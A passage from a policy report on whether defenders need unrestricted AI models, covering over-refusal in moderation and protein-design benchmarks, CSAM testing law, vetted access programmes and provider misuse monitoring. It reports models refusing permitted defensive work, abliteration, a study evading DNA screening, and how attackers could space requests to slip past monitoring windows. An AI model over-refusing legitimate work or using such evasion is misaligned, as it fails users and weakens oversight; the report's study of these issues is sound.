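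At those rates, a platform that gave 10,000 hateful posts to GPT-5 would get no label for about 2,200 of them, or about 650 with the trial method. The platform could treat every refusal as a sign of hate, but this would punish people who report abuse if the model also refuses posts that quote abuse to condemn it.

More evidence exists on a related task, rewriting hateful posts politely. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models tens of thousands of toxic English posts from three collections and asked them to detoxify each post while preserving its meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection. These rates include answers that rewrote the post but added a moral lecture, so they overstate how often a moderator would get no rewrite. The models are also fairly old, and include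 GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

The refusals fell unevenly on different groups. Im and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

*Bias ratio = a group's share of the refused posts ÷ its share of all the posts*

The ratio of a topic's refusal rate to the overall rate averaged 1.63 for posts about nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. So if a model refused 10% of posts overall, it would refuse about 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender. The models also tended to refuse the more toxic posts, which may explain part of the difference if attacks on nationalities are nastier on average. Swearing mattered less, and in one collection only about a fifth of the refused posts contained a swear word.

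*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that refusals vary with the group targeted, in this case when models were asked to write harmful text. A platform that relies on one general model could therefore protect some groups less well than others without anyone intending it.

The models in Im and colleagues' study also refused less often in most of the other languages tested than in English, and least often in Chinese. When the researchers translated English posts into Chinese, had a model rewrite them and translated the results back, refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. This remedy is simple and needs no unrestricted model. It might work less well for labelling, because translation would probably lose hidden hate such as a pun on the English word "race", one of Sun and colleagues' examples.

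Fewer refusals in a language can mean weaker safeguards for its speakers. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested requests that models ought to refuse. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of them in English and 1% in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. A moderator working in Yoruba may get few false refusals, but only because the safeguards barely work in that language.

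Some refusals look like technical errors. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked whether models would repeat a given text. DeepSeek's service often returned an error code with the message "Content Exists Risk" for correctly formatted requests. A moderation system that treats this as a technical fault and skips the post would leave abuse online without anyone noticing.

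Research on extremism has focused on what models write. *XGUARD* (2025), for example, graded six open models' answers to 3,840 prompts for danger on a five-level scale. It found persistent gaps in their safeguards, but a moderator can't tell from this whether a model would label a recruiting post. Comparable figures for labelling self-harm and sexual content seem to be missing.

### Models built for moderation

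Platforms can label posts without using a chat model. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes several hosted services that only label content, including OpenAI's Moderation API, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Jigsaw's Perspective API. They return a category or a score, so a moderator doesn't have to persuade a general assistant to discuss the post.

Meta's open-weight Llama Guard does similar work, sorting prompts and answers into predefined categories such as hate speech, self-harm and sexual content. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that such classifiers are limited by their categories and labelled training examples, and can miss subtle harm and harm in other languages.

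Whoever chooses a moderation model's categories also decides what it treats as abuse. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) tested three moderation models (Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge) on 257,210 sentences that had passed four simpler filters. Each model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe, or roughly 1.5% to 4.2%. Nearly 23% of Qwen3Guard's flags were for "politically sensitive topics", a category that many platforms would not want.

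Fixed categories can also leave out the early stages of child abuse. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares the categories of several safety tools. The categories in ShieldGemma, Google's open-weight moderation model, include harassment and sexually explicit text, whereas the CAREBench benchmark has a category for the tactics predators use before and alongside exploitation. An adult who asks a child to keep their friendship secret may be grooming the child without writing anything explicit.

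OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, which lets the platform supply the rules. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models trained to label text under whatever policy they receive. An invented case shows how a decision comes about:

1. The platform writes a policy: "Label 1 if the post threatens someone with violence. Label 0 if it reports or condemns a threat."
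2. Its software sends the policy as the model's instructions and a post as the text to judge. Suppose the post reads, "He said he'd burn my house down. Who do I call?"
3. The model compares the post with the policy. The post contains a threat, but the writer is reporting it.
4. It returns the label 0 along with its reasoning, which a moderator can check.
5. The platform's software acts on the label. It leaves this post up, and would hide a post labelled 1 or send it to a person.

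If the platform later wants a separate label for reported threats, so that someone can offer help, it can edit the policy without retraining anything.

The larger of the two models scored 46.3% on OpenAI's own test of accuracy across multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Applying several policies is probably harder than making one yes-or-no decision, but a score below 50% is still a reason to have people check the results. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples do better than these models on complex tasks. The two models suit platforms that lack such examples or whose rules keep changing.

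Cost matters less here than for the self-hosted security models. The smaller model fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, as TechInformed reports, while GLM-5.2 normally needs a server with eight data-centre processors. The smaller model may still be too slow to read every post on a large platform, but the platform could screen posts with a faster classifier and send the model only the doubtful ones.

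OpenAI developed the models with advice from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up in 2025 with $27 million. ROOST wants to give smaller platforms open-source tools, such as consoles for human moderators, policy templates and test data. ROOST and OpenAI also wrote a guide to drafting policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, and ROOST runs a community for people who use open models in moderation.

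These classifiers weaken the argument that defenders' needs justify releasing unrestricted general models. Moderators can download them, alter them and keep users' posts in-house, yet an abuser gains little from a model trained to label abuse. He could test his own posts on it until one passed, but with gpt-oss-safeguard he would also need the platform's policy, which may be private. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, whose weights were already public, so the release probably added little to what a criminal could do. Moderators still need a general model for some tasks, such as writing realistic threats for a test set or summarizing a year of forum messages.

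### Child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material is the hard case, because possessing or making it is a crime in many countries even when the purpose is to prevent abuse. Much of the detection can be done without a language model. In hash matching, a platform computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images, so that no one has to look at those images again.

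Hash matching can't recognise a new image. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has announced that it will require certain services to use automated tools to find previously unknown child sexual abuse material, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. The duty should apply from early 2027 if Parliament approves. gpt-oss-safeguard can't detect new images because it handles only text.

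Testing an image generator is legally harder still. To find out whether a model can produce abuse images, a tester has to try to make one, and succeeding may be an offence. According to a UK government policy paper, developers therefore could not identify when their safeguards failed. Meanwhile, the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

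In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting "authorised testers" examine models. The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025) reported that the testers could include AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted the law to make testing compulsory.

The resulting law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, does less than the announcement suggests. Since 29 June 2026, section 111 has let the responsible minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences, including making or possessing indecent images of children and sharing intimate images without consent. The regulations can set conditions and fees. But the section doesn't authorise any testers, and the government does not appear to have made any regulations yet. Until it does, a company that tests its model for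 this material can't rely on the new defence.

The same act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. These provisions were still not in force in late August 2026, although the Free Press Journal describes the offence as already law. They include a defence for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but a tester would have to prove it after being charged, whereas authorisation would give permission beforehand.

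American law offers testers less protection. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) cites a federal statute that has covered obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse since 2003, and a 2024 public notice that AI-made abuse material is illegal. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, researchers at Stanford have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would legally protect companies that test their models for this material. Congress does not appear to have created one.

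Several pending bills cover related activities but not such tests. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* describes one from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim that would protect companies that follow guidelines on removing abuse images from training data. Another would shield approved cloud companies that store such material for the police. It passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*. Senators thought even police contractors needed this protection, which suggests that a private investigator would face serious legal risk. Merely holding abuse images can be a crime, even as evidence, whereas other laws limit what evidence a defender may share.

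Some testing can avoid images altogether. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers' own paper on a Swiss open-weight model, used published decisions of the Swiss Supreme Court, which describe clearly illegal abuse, to test whether the model would help an abuser. The model refused much more often than its predecessor. An abliterated version was no more compliant than abliterated models of the same size that anyone could already download. This method suits text models, but it can't show what an image generator would draw.

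Open weights have also made the problem worse. Many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models, according to Tech Policy Press. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says that offenders train off-the-shelf models on abuse images and sell the results. Child-protection workers therefore have their own reason to fear the release of more capable image models.

A tester who uses an open-weight model avoids the provider's refusal but is still subject to the criminal law. His legal risk could even increase, because a successful test on his own machine means he has made and possesses an illegal image, whereas no such image exists when a hosted model refuses.

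## Biosecurity work

People who defend against disease need answers such as an explanation of how a toxin works or a design for a protein that blocks it, while content moderators can often use a model that only labels text. Developers restrict such biology answers especially tightly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable passed those questions to an older model, which angered AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

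### Who asks, and what they ask

A screener at a DNA-synthesis company may want to know what an unfamiliar sequence in an order does, or whether an altered toxin would still be poisonous. An outbreak analyst asks which mutations could help a new virus spread, as would someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Vaccine and diagnostics researchers work with the pathogen itself or design molecules that stick to it.

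People who evaluate AI risk deliberately ask models dangerous questions. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably falls below the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. But they thought this level of evaluation would be too shallow for more powerful models.

It is hard to write a filter that separates legitimate researchers from attackers. Anthropic notes that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

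### Why the threshold is lower than in software

A developer that wanted to minimise expected harm could use this rule:

*Block a request if p × H > (1 − p) × C*

Here *p* is the chance that the sender is malicious, *H* is the extra harm a malicious sender could do with the answer, and *C* is the harm done by blocking an honest sender. If *H* is 100 times *C*, the developer should block once *p* passes about 1%. If *H* is a million times *C*, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and hardly any question about viruses is that unlikely to come from a malicious sender.

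Several differences bring biology closer to the second case. Deaths from an epidemic are irreversible, while data lost in a cyberattack can often be restored from a backup. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines within days, but a new vaccine takes months or years to develop and then has to reach everyone at risk. Far fewer people also have a professional reason to ask about altering a virus than about scanning a server, so the same number of attackers makes up a larger share of those who ask, which raises *p*.

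People can reasonably disagree about the sizes of *H* and *C* in this rule. *H* counts only the extra harm, so blocking achieves little if an attacker can get equally good help elsewhere. Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant capabilities that are not available elsewhere. If this is right, *H* is large, but this is the company's own assessment. *C* is not always small. A blocked student loses a few minutes, but blocking a vaccine team during an outbreak might cause a delay that leads to more deaths, and the same threshold has to apply to both.

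### Blocks in ordinary traffic

Anthropic's early figures suggested that strict filters rarely block honest users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that learn from a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. On 5,000 ordinary conversations with Claude, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also added 23.7% to the computing cost.

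A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. The newer system runs a lightweight check on all traffic and sends only about 5.5% of it to a second, more thorough filter, reducing the extra computation to 3.5%. Anthropic measured this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

Neither figure is a good guide to how often biologists are blocked, because most people who use Claude never ask about pathogens. As in security work, a low average can hide a high rate in a small group. If biologists sent one request in 1,000 and every blocked request was theirs, half of their requests would be blocked. Both figures also predate Fable 5 and its much broader filter.

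In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable's biology filter and retrained it, which cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, by about 85% in its tests. Patients asking about lab results and students learning biology gained the most. But Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic admitted that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Defenders were therefore among the users the update helped least, though they still got lower-quality answers from Opus 5.

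### Refusals in protein design

The most detailed measurements come from *RefusalBench*, which tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks in May 2026. Each task had three versions, each with a different protein. The "benign" version used a harmless human protein. The "borderline" version used a protein from a serious pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and the "dual-use" version used a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Because the task stayed the same, any difference in refusals between versions should come from the protein. The test also included 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, which every model should refuse.

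| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
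| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Which model did best depends on whether models should answer dual-use requests. *RefusalBench* scores a model by subtracting its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts, so refusing dual-use prompts raises the score. Grok 4.20 ranks first with 0.787. One of the dual-use prompts asks for a protein that binds tightly to a toxin made by *Staphylococcus* bacteria, which someone developing a test or treatment for the toxin might want.

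For such a researcher, the dual-use prompts are legitimate and models should refuse only the 15 openly harmful ones. Scored that way, with the refusal-quality formula that Saebo and colleagues used for security work, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 0.79, the open-weight GLM-5 0.64, Grok 0.18 and all four Claude models zero. So a biodefender in May 2026 could have used an ordinary hosted model that answered most of the dual-use prompts and still refused nearly all the openly harmful ones. However, the 15 harmful prompts stated their purpose, which a real attacker would disguise. Some answers may also have been incomplete, since half of the 18 leading models often answered dual-use prompts but left out substantial parts.

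The Claude models refused requests to build more often than requests to analyse, much as the security models did. On benign proteins, they refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. With borderline pathogens, they refused 35% of requests for data-analysis scripts and all other requests. An outbreak analyst working on tuberculosis data would therefore have fared better than a vaccine designer. A DNA screener would have gained little, because she works with organisms in the dual-use group, for which Claude refused even the scripts.

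Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about a third of the benign prompts, whereas Opus 4.7 refused more than three quarters. All three models refused every dual-use prompt, so on this test Opus 4.7 blocked more benign prompts without blocking any more dual-use ones. The added strictness may have made the model harder to jailbreak, which the test did not measure.

Kimi K2.6, which belongs to the same family as the open-weight Kimi K3, refused the most requests. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused almost none, even when the requests were openly harmful.

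*RefusalBench* built its prompts from templates and public databases, so its figures don't show how often working scientists are blocked. They also cover only one branch of biology. There is less evidence for chemistry, though *RefusalBench* cites an older test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances and Mistral's model tried to answer them all.

### The DNA-screening study

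The best case for open tools in biodefence comes from a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues asked whether AI could disguise a dangerous protein from the software that DNA companies use to check orders. That check is important because synthesis turns a digital design into physical material, as the companion paper *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* explains.

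Screening software looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, but a protein-design program can propose a sequence that differs from the original and might still do the same job. According to heise online's *Study*, researchers used open-source programs of this kind to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and tested them on four commercial screening systems, which failed to flag thousands of them.

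The researchers then worked with the industry to improve the software, and the companies deployed the patches. In a second trial, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. That figure covers the variants the researchers thought most likely to keep the original protein's function, not all 75,000. Whether a variant keeps that function is a computer prediction, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would be harmful if someone made them.

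The patch covers redesigned versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. Predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous is harder, according to a comment published by the Science Media Centre, because the software has nothing to compare them with.

The study clearly helped defenders, but it supports only part of the argument for unrestricted models. The researchers needed specialised design tools that would work on toxins. These tools take in a protein and return new sequences, so the researchers did not need a chatbot that never refuses. A hosted version of the tools could still have blocked a list of toxins. The researchers would then have needed an exemption, which a company like Microsoft could probably have negotiated.

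Open access made the test realistic. The researchers wanted to know what an attacker could do with tools that anyone can download, so they had to use those tools. But that means open release had helped create the weakness they repaired. To avoid adding to it, they placed their sensitive data under tiered access, so what an applicant can see depends on vetting.

Chatbots and design tools are becoming harder to separate, because scientists now use general models as agents that run specialised design programs. *RefusalBench* cites a test called ABLE, in which agents had to use two such programs, ProteinMPNN and AlphaFold3. Three of the six leading models refused every task. A team that repeated the Microsoft study with an agent might therefore run into refusals, though it could still operate the design programs by hand.

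### Vetted access for life scientists

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". OpenAI now offers vetted organisations two main routes around them. One, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers the company's general models. Its approved uses include vaccines, diagnostics, public health and biosecurity, which cover most of the defenders described here. In return, an organisation has to name someone to watch for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

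The other route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the model launched in April for American businesses and became available in September to eligible organisations worldwide. In one test, the model predicted what unpublished RNA sequences do, and the best of its ten attempts beat more than 95% of human experts. Applicants must show that their research has a clear public benefit, and they must limit access to approved staff.

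Some defenders get this model free. In May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access for vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines among the projects OpenAI supports.

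Anthropic took longer to offer anything similar. Its *Rare disease research grants*, which closed to applications in August 2026, said only that projects likely to trigger the biology filters might be eligible for exemptions. In September, the company's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced an access programme developed with the US government, with enrolment for scientists expected to open soon. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

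By November 2026, vetted life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on a broad test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%, so the safeguards hardly mattered. The page reports no Fable score for designing proteins that bind to a target, where Mythos scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. These are Anthropic's own tests, but they suggest that most scientists need no special access, while a protein designer gains a lot from approval and rather less from using the strongest model.

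Anthropic's 30-day data retention applies to Mythos too. Some security teams can keep zero data retention for Mythos 5.2 until customer-held logs are available, but Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists. A vaccine company with secret designs might therefore avoid the refusals but still be unwilling to send its data.

Vetting by credentials is also less reliable in biology than elsewhere, because the people best able to misuse an answer are trained scientists. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* reports that Anthropic said in September it had stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. A Reuters report, carried as Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, is more cautious. It refers to examples where the systems "could have been used" towards such weapons and notes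 that the claim met some scepticism. Even on this weaker reading, a university post and a real laboratory don't prove good intent. OpenAI's demand that organisations watch their own staff is a sensible response, although it relies on the employer to notice misuse.

### Leaving dangerous data out of biological models

None of these checks work on a model that anyone can download, so some scientists want to limit what such a model learns. More than 100 have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

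The idea has an advantage over trained refusals because abliteration can't give a model knowledge it never learned. Developers could then publish a biological model that is useful for most research but poor at the riskiest tasks.

One objection is that an attacker could retrain the model on the missing data. *RefusalBench* took its toxins and pathogen proteins from UniProt, a public database, so anyone could still get such records if a developer left them out of a model. Retraining takes skill and computing power, which would stop some people. Controls would achieve more for data not yet published, such as results from new experiments on what makes a virus spread.

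The other objection is that limiting what models learn would also hinder defenders. Wittmann and colleagues found the gap in DNA screening because their tools were good at redesigning dangerous proteins. With tools that had learned nothing about such proteins, they might have disguised the proteins less well and concluded that the screening worked. Vaccine designers and outbreak analysts would also have a weaker model for the organisms they study.

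A compromise would be to publish a model trained without the sensitive data and give vetted defenders a version trained on all the data, much as the screening study did with its own results. The case for this compromise depends on how much skill and money it takes to restore the missing knowledge. If a graduate student could restore it in a week, excluding the data would mainly inconvenience people who follow the rules.

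## Evidence that may not be sent to an outside provider

The third premise is that defenders cannot send some of their data to an outside provider. This is strictly true of only a few kinds of data. Most of the rules that people cite for it let an outside company process the data under certain conditions. But those conditions often limit who may read the data, and providers of hosted models want to store and review the traffic of users for whom they loosen safeguards.

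### What each rule requires

The rules on classified information come closest to a flat ban. In the United States, people may see it only if they have a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, and they may handle it only on systems that the government has approved for that level of secrecy. A military analyst therefore can't paste a classified intrusion report into an ordinary hosted model, regardless of the contract with the provider. The rules still allow outside companies to be involved. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for secret and top-secret work, and a model approved for such a region could process the report there.

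Export-controlled information need not be secret, but American companies generally need a licence to share it with foreign nationals. Defenders may have to handle it when, for example, an intruder copies missile drawings from a manufacturer and they need to work out what was in the stolen files. Under the US arms-export rules, showing the drawings to a foreign engineer counts as an export even if he works in California. Since 2020 a company has been able to store such files in a commercial cloud without a licence, provided that it encrypts them from end to end, gives no third party the means to decrypt them and avoids certain countries. A backup can meet these conditions, but an ordinary hosted model can't, because it has to process the decrypted text. To use a hosted model, the manufacturer would need a licence or a service that only "US persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents)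 can access. American controls on the technology behind intrusion software exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response, so exploits are less of a problem.

The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) mostly sets conditions on sharing police data with outside companies, rather than forbidding it. The policy governs data that the FBI supplies to police forces, such as criminal histories. A newer version took effect in June 2026, according to the California Department of Justice (2026). The Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *MNJIS 5002 CJDN Network Security Policy* (2025) expressly lists hosted cloud services among the places where an agency may process this data. According to the police-software company OpenFox, an agency using a cloud service must document who is responsible for what, where the data is and who can access the encryption keys.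 Approval under FedRAMP, the federal scheme for vetting cloud services, helps but isn't enough by itself.

The hardest condition for an AI company to meet is probably staff screening. The FBI has long required fingerprint-based background checks for anyone with access to unencrypted criminal-justice data, including contractors. If a provider's reviewers might open a flagged prompt containing such data, the provider would have to put those reviewers through the checks.

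HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, lets a hospital pass patient records to a contractor that signs a "business associate agreement" promising to protect the data and report breaches. The law doesn't require the contractor to delete everything immediately. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page about its most capable models, refers customers with such an agreement to a list of configurations in which they may use those models. So a hospital needs the right contract and settings, but not necessarily its own model.

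European data-protection law, the GDPR, also allows outside processing, provided that the contract binds the processor to the customer's instructions and that any data leaving Europe has further legal protection. The law recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data. But a provider that keeps prompts to look for misuse may be pursuing a purpose of its own. It might then have legal duties as a "controller", and the customer would need a legal basis for giving it the data for that purpose. Businesses have also told Anthropic that they must notify all their customers and update contracts each time they add a data vendor.

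Threat intelligence is different because the limit comes from whoever shared it. Security teams label reports under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which tells recipients how far they may pass something on:

- RED: only the people in the original exchange
- AMBER+STRICT: the recipient's organisation, where people need to know
- AMBER: the organisation and its clients, where they need to know
- GREEN: the wider security community
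- CLEAR: anyone

The protocol is a convention, not a law. The White House's *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024) describes it as based on trust that recipients will respect the sharer's wishes. Contracts can still make it binding. FS-ISAC, through which banks exchange warnings, has written the labels into its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*. The *Data Handling Policy* of RH-ISAC, a similar group for retailers and hotels, requires members to get explicit permission from the source before sharing more widely.

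It isn't obvious whether pasting a report into a hosted model counts as sharing it. *Traffic Light Protocol* defines clients as those who receive security services from the organisation. A model provider supplies a service to the organisation, so on a literal reading it is neither the organisation nor a client, and AMBER excludes it. But that reading would also exclude the company that hosts the recipient's email, even though reports often arrive by email. A more workable test might be whether anyone at the supplier can read the report. Under that test, whether the recipient may use the model would depend on the provider's retention and review rules.

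### Why looser safeguards come with monitoring

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes pairing more permissive models with stronger verification and misuse monitoring. A provider that lets an account write exploits has fewer ways to limit the damage if a criminal steals the login. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that a stolen key is hard to spot because each request looks ordinary by itself.

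The arithmetic shows why a provider would want to compare requests over time:

*Odds that an account is malicious = starting odds × rⁿ*

Here *r* is how many times more common a certain kind of request is from attackers than from honest users, and *n* is how many such requests the provider can compare. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious and *r* is 3. After one request, the chance that the account is malicious is about 0.03%. After ten, it is about 86%, assuming each request is independent evidence. If the attacker spreads out the ten requests so that only five fall within the period the provider can see, the chance drops to about 2.4%. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic has not said how long its monitoring window is under the new system, or argued that 30 days specifically is necessary.

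The same formula suggests that monitoring reveals less about vetted users. An honest penetration tester asks for exploits almost as often as an attacker does, so *r* is close to 1. If *r* is 1.2, ten requests raise the chance from 0.01% to only about 0.06%. A provider would learn more from a sudden change, such as a hospital's account starting to scan another country's government. It could detect some such changes without storing whole prompts, but it would still need some record of the account's past activity.

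Anthropic expected its data retention policy to be unpopular and to threaten its business but considered it essential, according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Defenders with highly sensitive evidence are therefore awkward applicants, because they want the provider to refuse fewer requests and see less of their work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI warned in April 2026 that permissive models might come with limits on uses it could not see, particularly under zero data retention. It was most concerned about customers who reached its models through other companies' platforms, where it knew less about who was using them and why.

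### Where the two programmes stand

Both companies have since moved towards letting vetted defenders keep their data, but the new arrangements are not yet open to everyone.

By default, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires human review of anything its automated systems flag, in addition to data retention. An organisation with a retention exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme with zero retention, but only for internal work. A consultancy investigating a client's break-in is doing external work, so the exemption doesn't cover the client's evidence.

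On Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud customers use Claude, the rule has the opposite effect. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flags, so only organisations with an exemption, the customers who insist most on privacy, can use the programme there. Customers willing to accept retention have to wait or use another platform.

The exemption is meant to be temporary, and Anthropic can withdraw it. *Covered Models* describes zero retention for Fable as a transition to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that keeps logs in the customer's own cloud account. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. The 30-day requirement remains, and only the place of storage has changed, as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

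Anthropic began releasing an early version of the system in late November 2026. According to Metz, it works like this:

1. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the customer's stored data for 15 minutes at a time.
2. If it finds signs of a sophisticated attack, the customer gets an alert with details from the transcript.
3. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't open the data behind it.
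4. The customer decides how to respond.

The last step protects privacy, and it also requires someone on the customer's staff to read the alerts. A large bank already has people for this, but a small hospital may not.

OpenAI requires separate applications for security access and zero retention. A customer approved for Daybreak must still request zero retention for the exact account and type of connection, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Projects with zero retention generally also need Private Safety Processing, and OpenAI tells customers of its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber to check for this if a request fails.

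OpenAI's Private Safety Processing resembles Anthropic's system. Automated checks compare related requests while the content stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted under the customer's keys. OpenAI sees only the type and severity of a suspected problem. It began rolling the system out in September 2026, but by late November only a small group of companies had it, and OpenAI had announced no date for a wider launch. A defender who qualifies for both GPT-6 Cyber and zero retention may therefore still have to wait for Private Safety Processing before using them together.

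A defender with secret evidence is also at a disadvantage if the checks wrongly flag its work. OpenAI can act against an account based on an alert, without seeing the content. The customer can appeal by sharing the relevant material, but a team that chose zero retention because it isn't allowed to disclose its evidence can't do that. It would have to describe the work in general terms, which might not be enough.

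Under both systems, the model still processes readable text on someone else's computers. OpenAI is testing a further step, Private Inference, with a few customers. It uses confidential computing, in which a processor isolates a program so that even the machine's operator can't look inside. In a typical design, the customer's software requests a signed statement from the hardware of what code is running, a check called remote attestation. If the code is what the provider promised, the software encrypts the prompt so that only the isolated program can decrypt it, and the answer comes back encrypted.

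In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that such techniques can give strong guarantees about access to data and still support safeguards. If they work, they would largely satisfy rules about who may read evidence. They would not satisfy a rule that data must stay in a certain building, and a regulator would still have to accept the guarantees.

### From an ordinary account to an offline model

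A defender can choose among roughly six degrees of separation from the provider:

| Option | Who can read the evidence | What remains afterwards | Evidence that it could suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | The provider's systems, and its staff in some cases | Prompts and answers, for at least 30 days with Fable and Mythos | Malware samples, public reports |
| Zero data retention | The provider's systems during processing | Nearly nothing at the provider | Health records and European personal data, with the right contract |
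| Government cloud | Systems and staff that meet the government's rules | Depends on the contract | Police data, export-controlled files, and classified files in approved regions |
| Storage under the customer's control | The provider's systems during processing, then automated scans | Logs in the customer's own account | Bank records, much AMBER intelligence |
| Closed model on the customer's site | Only the customer, if the system is disconnected | Whatever the customer keeps | Nearly anything, if the site has the necessary approval |
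| Open-weight model offline | Only the customer | Whatever the customer keeps | The same, including tasks that the closed model refuses |

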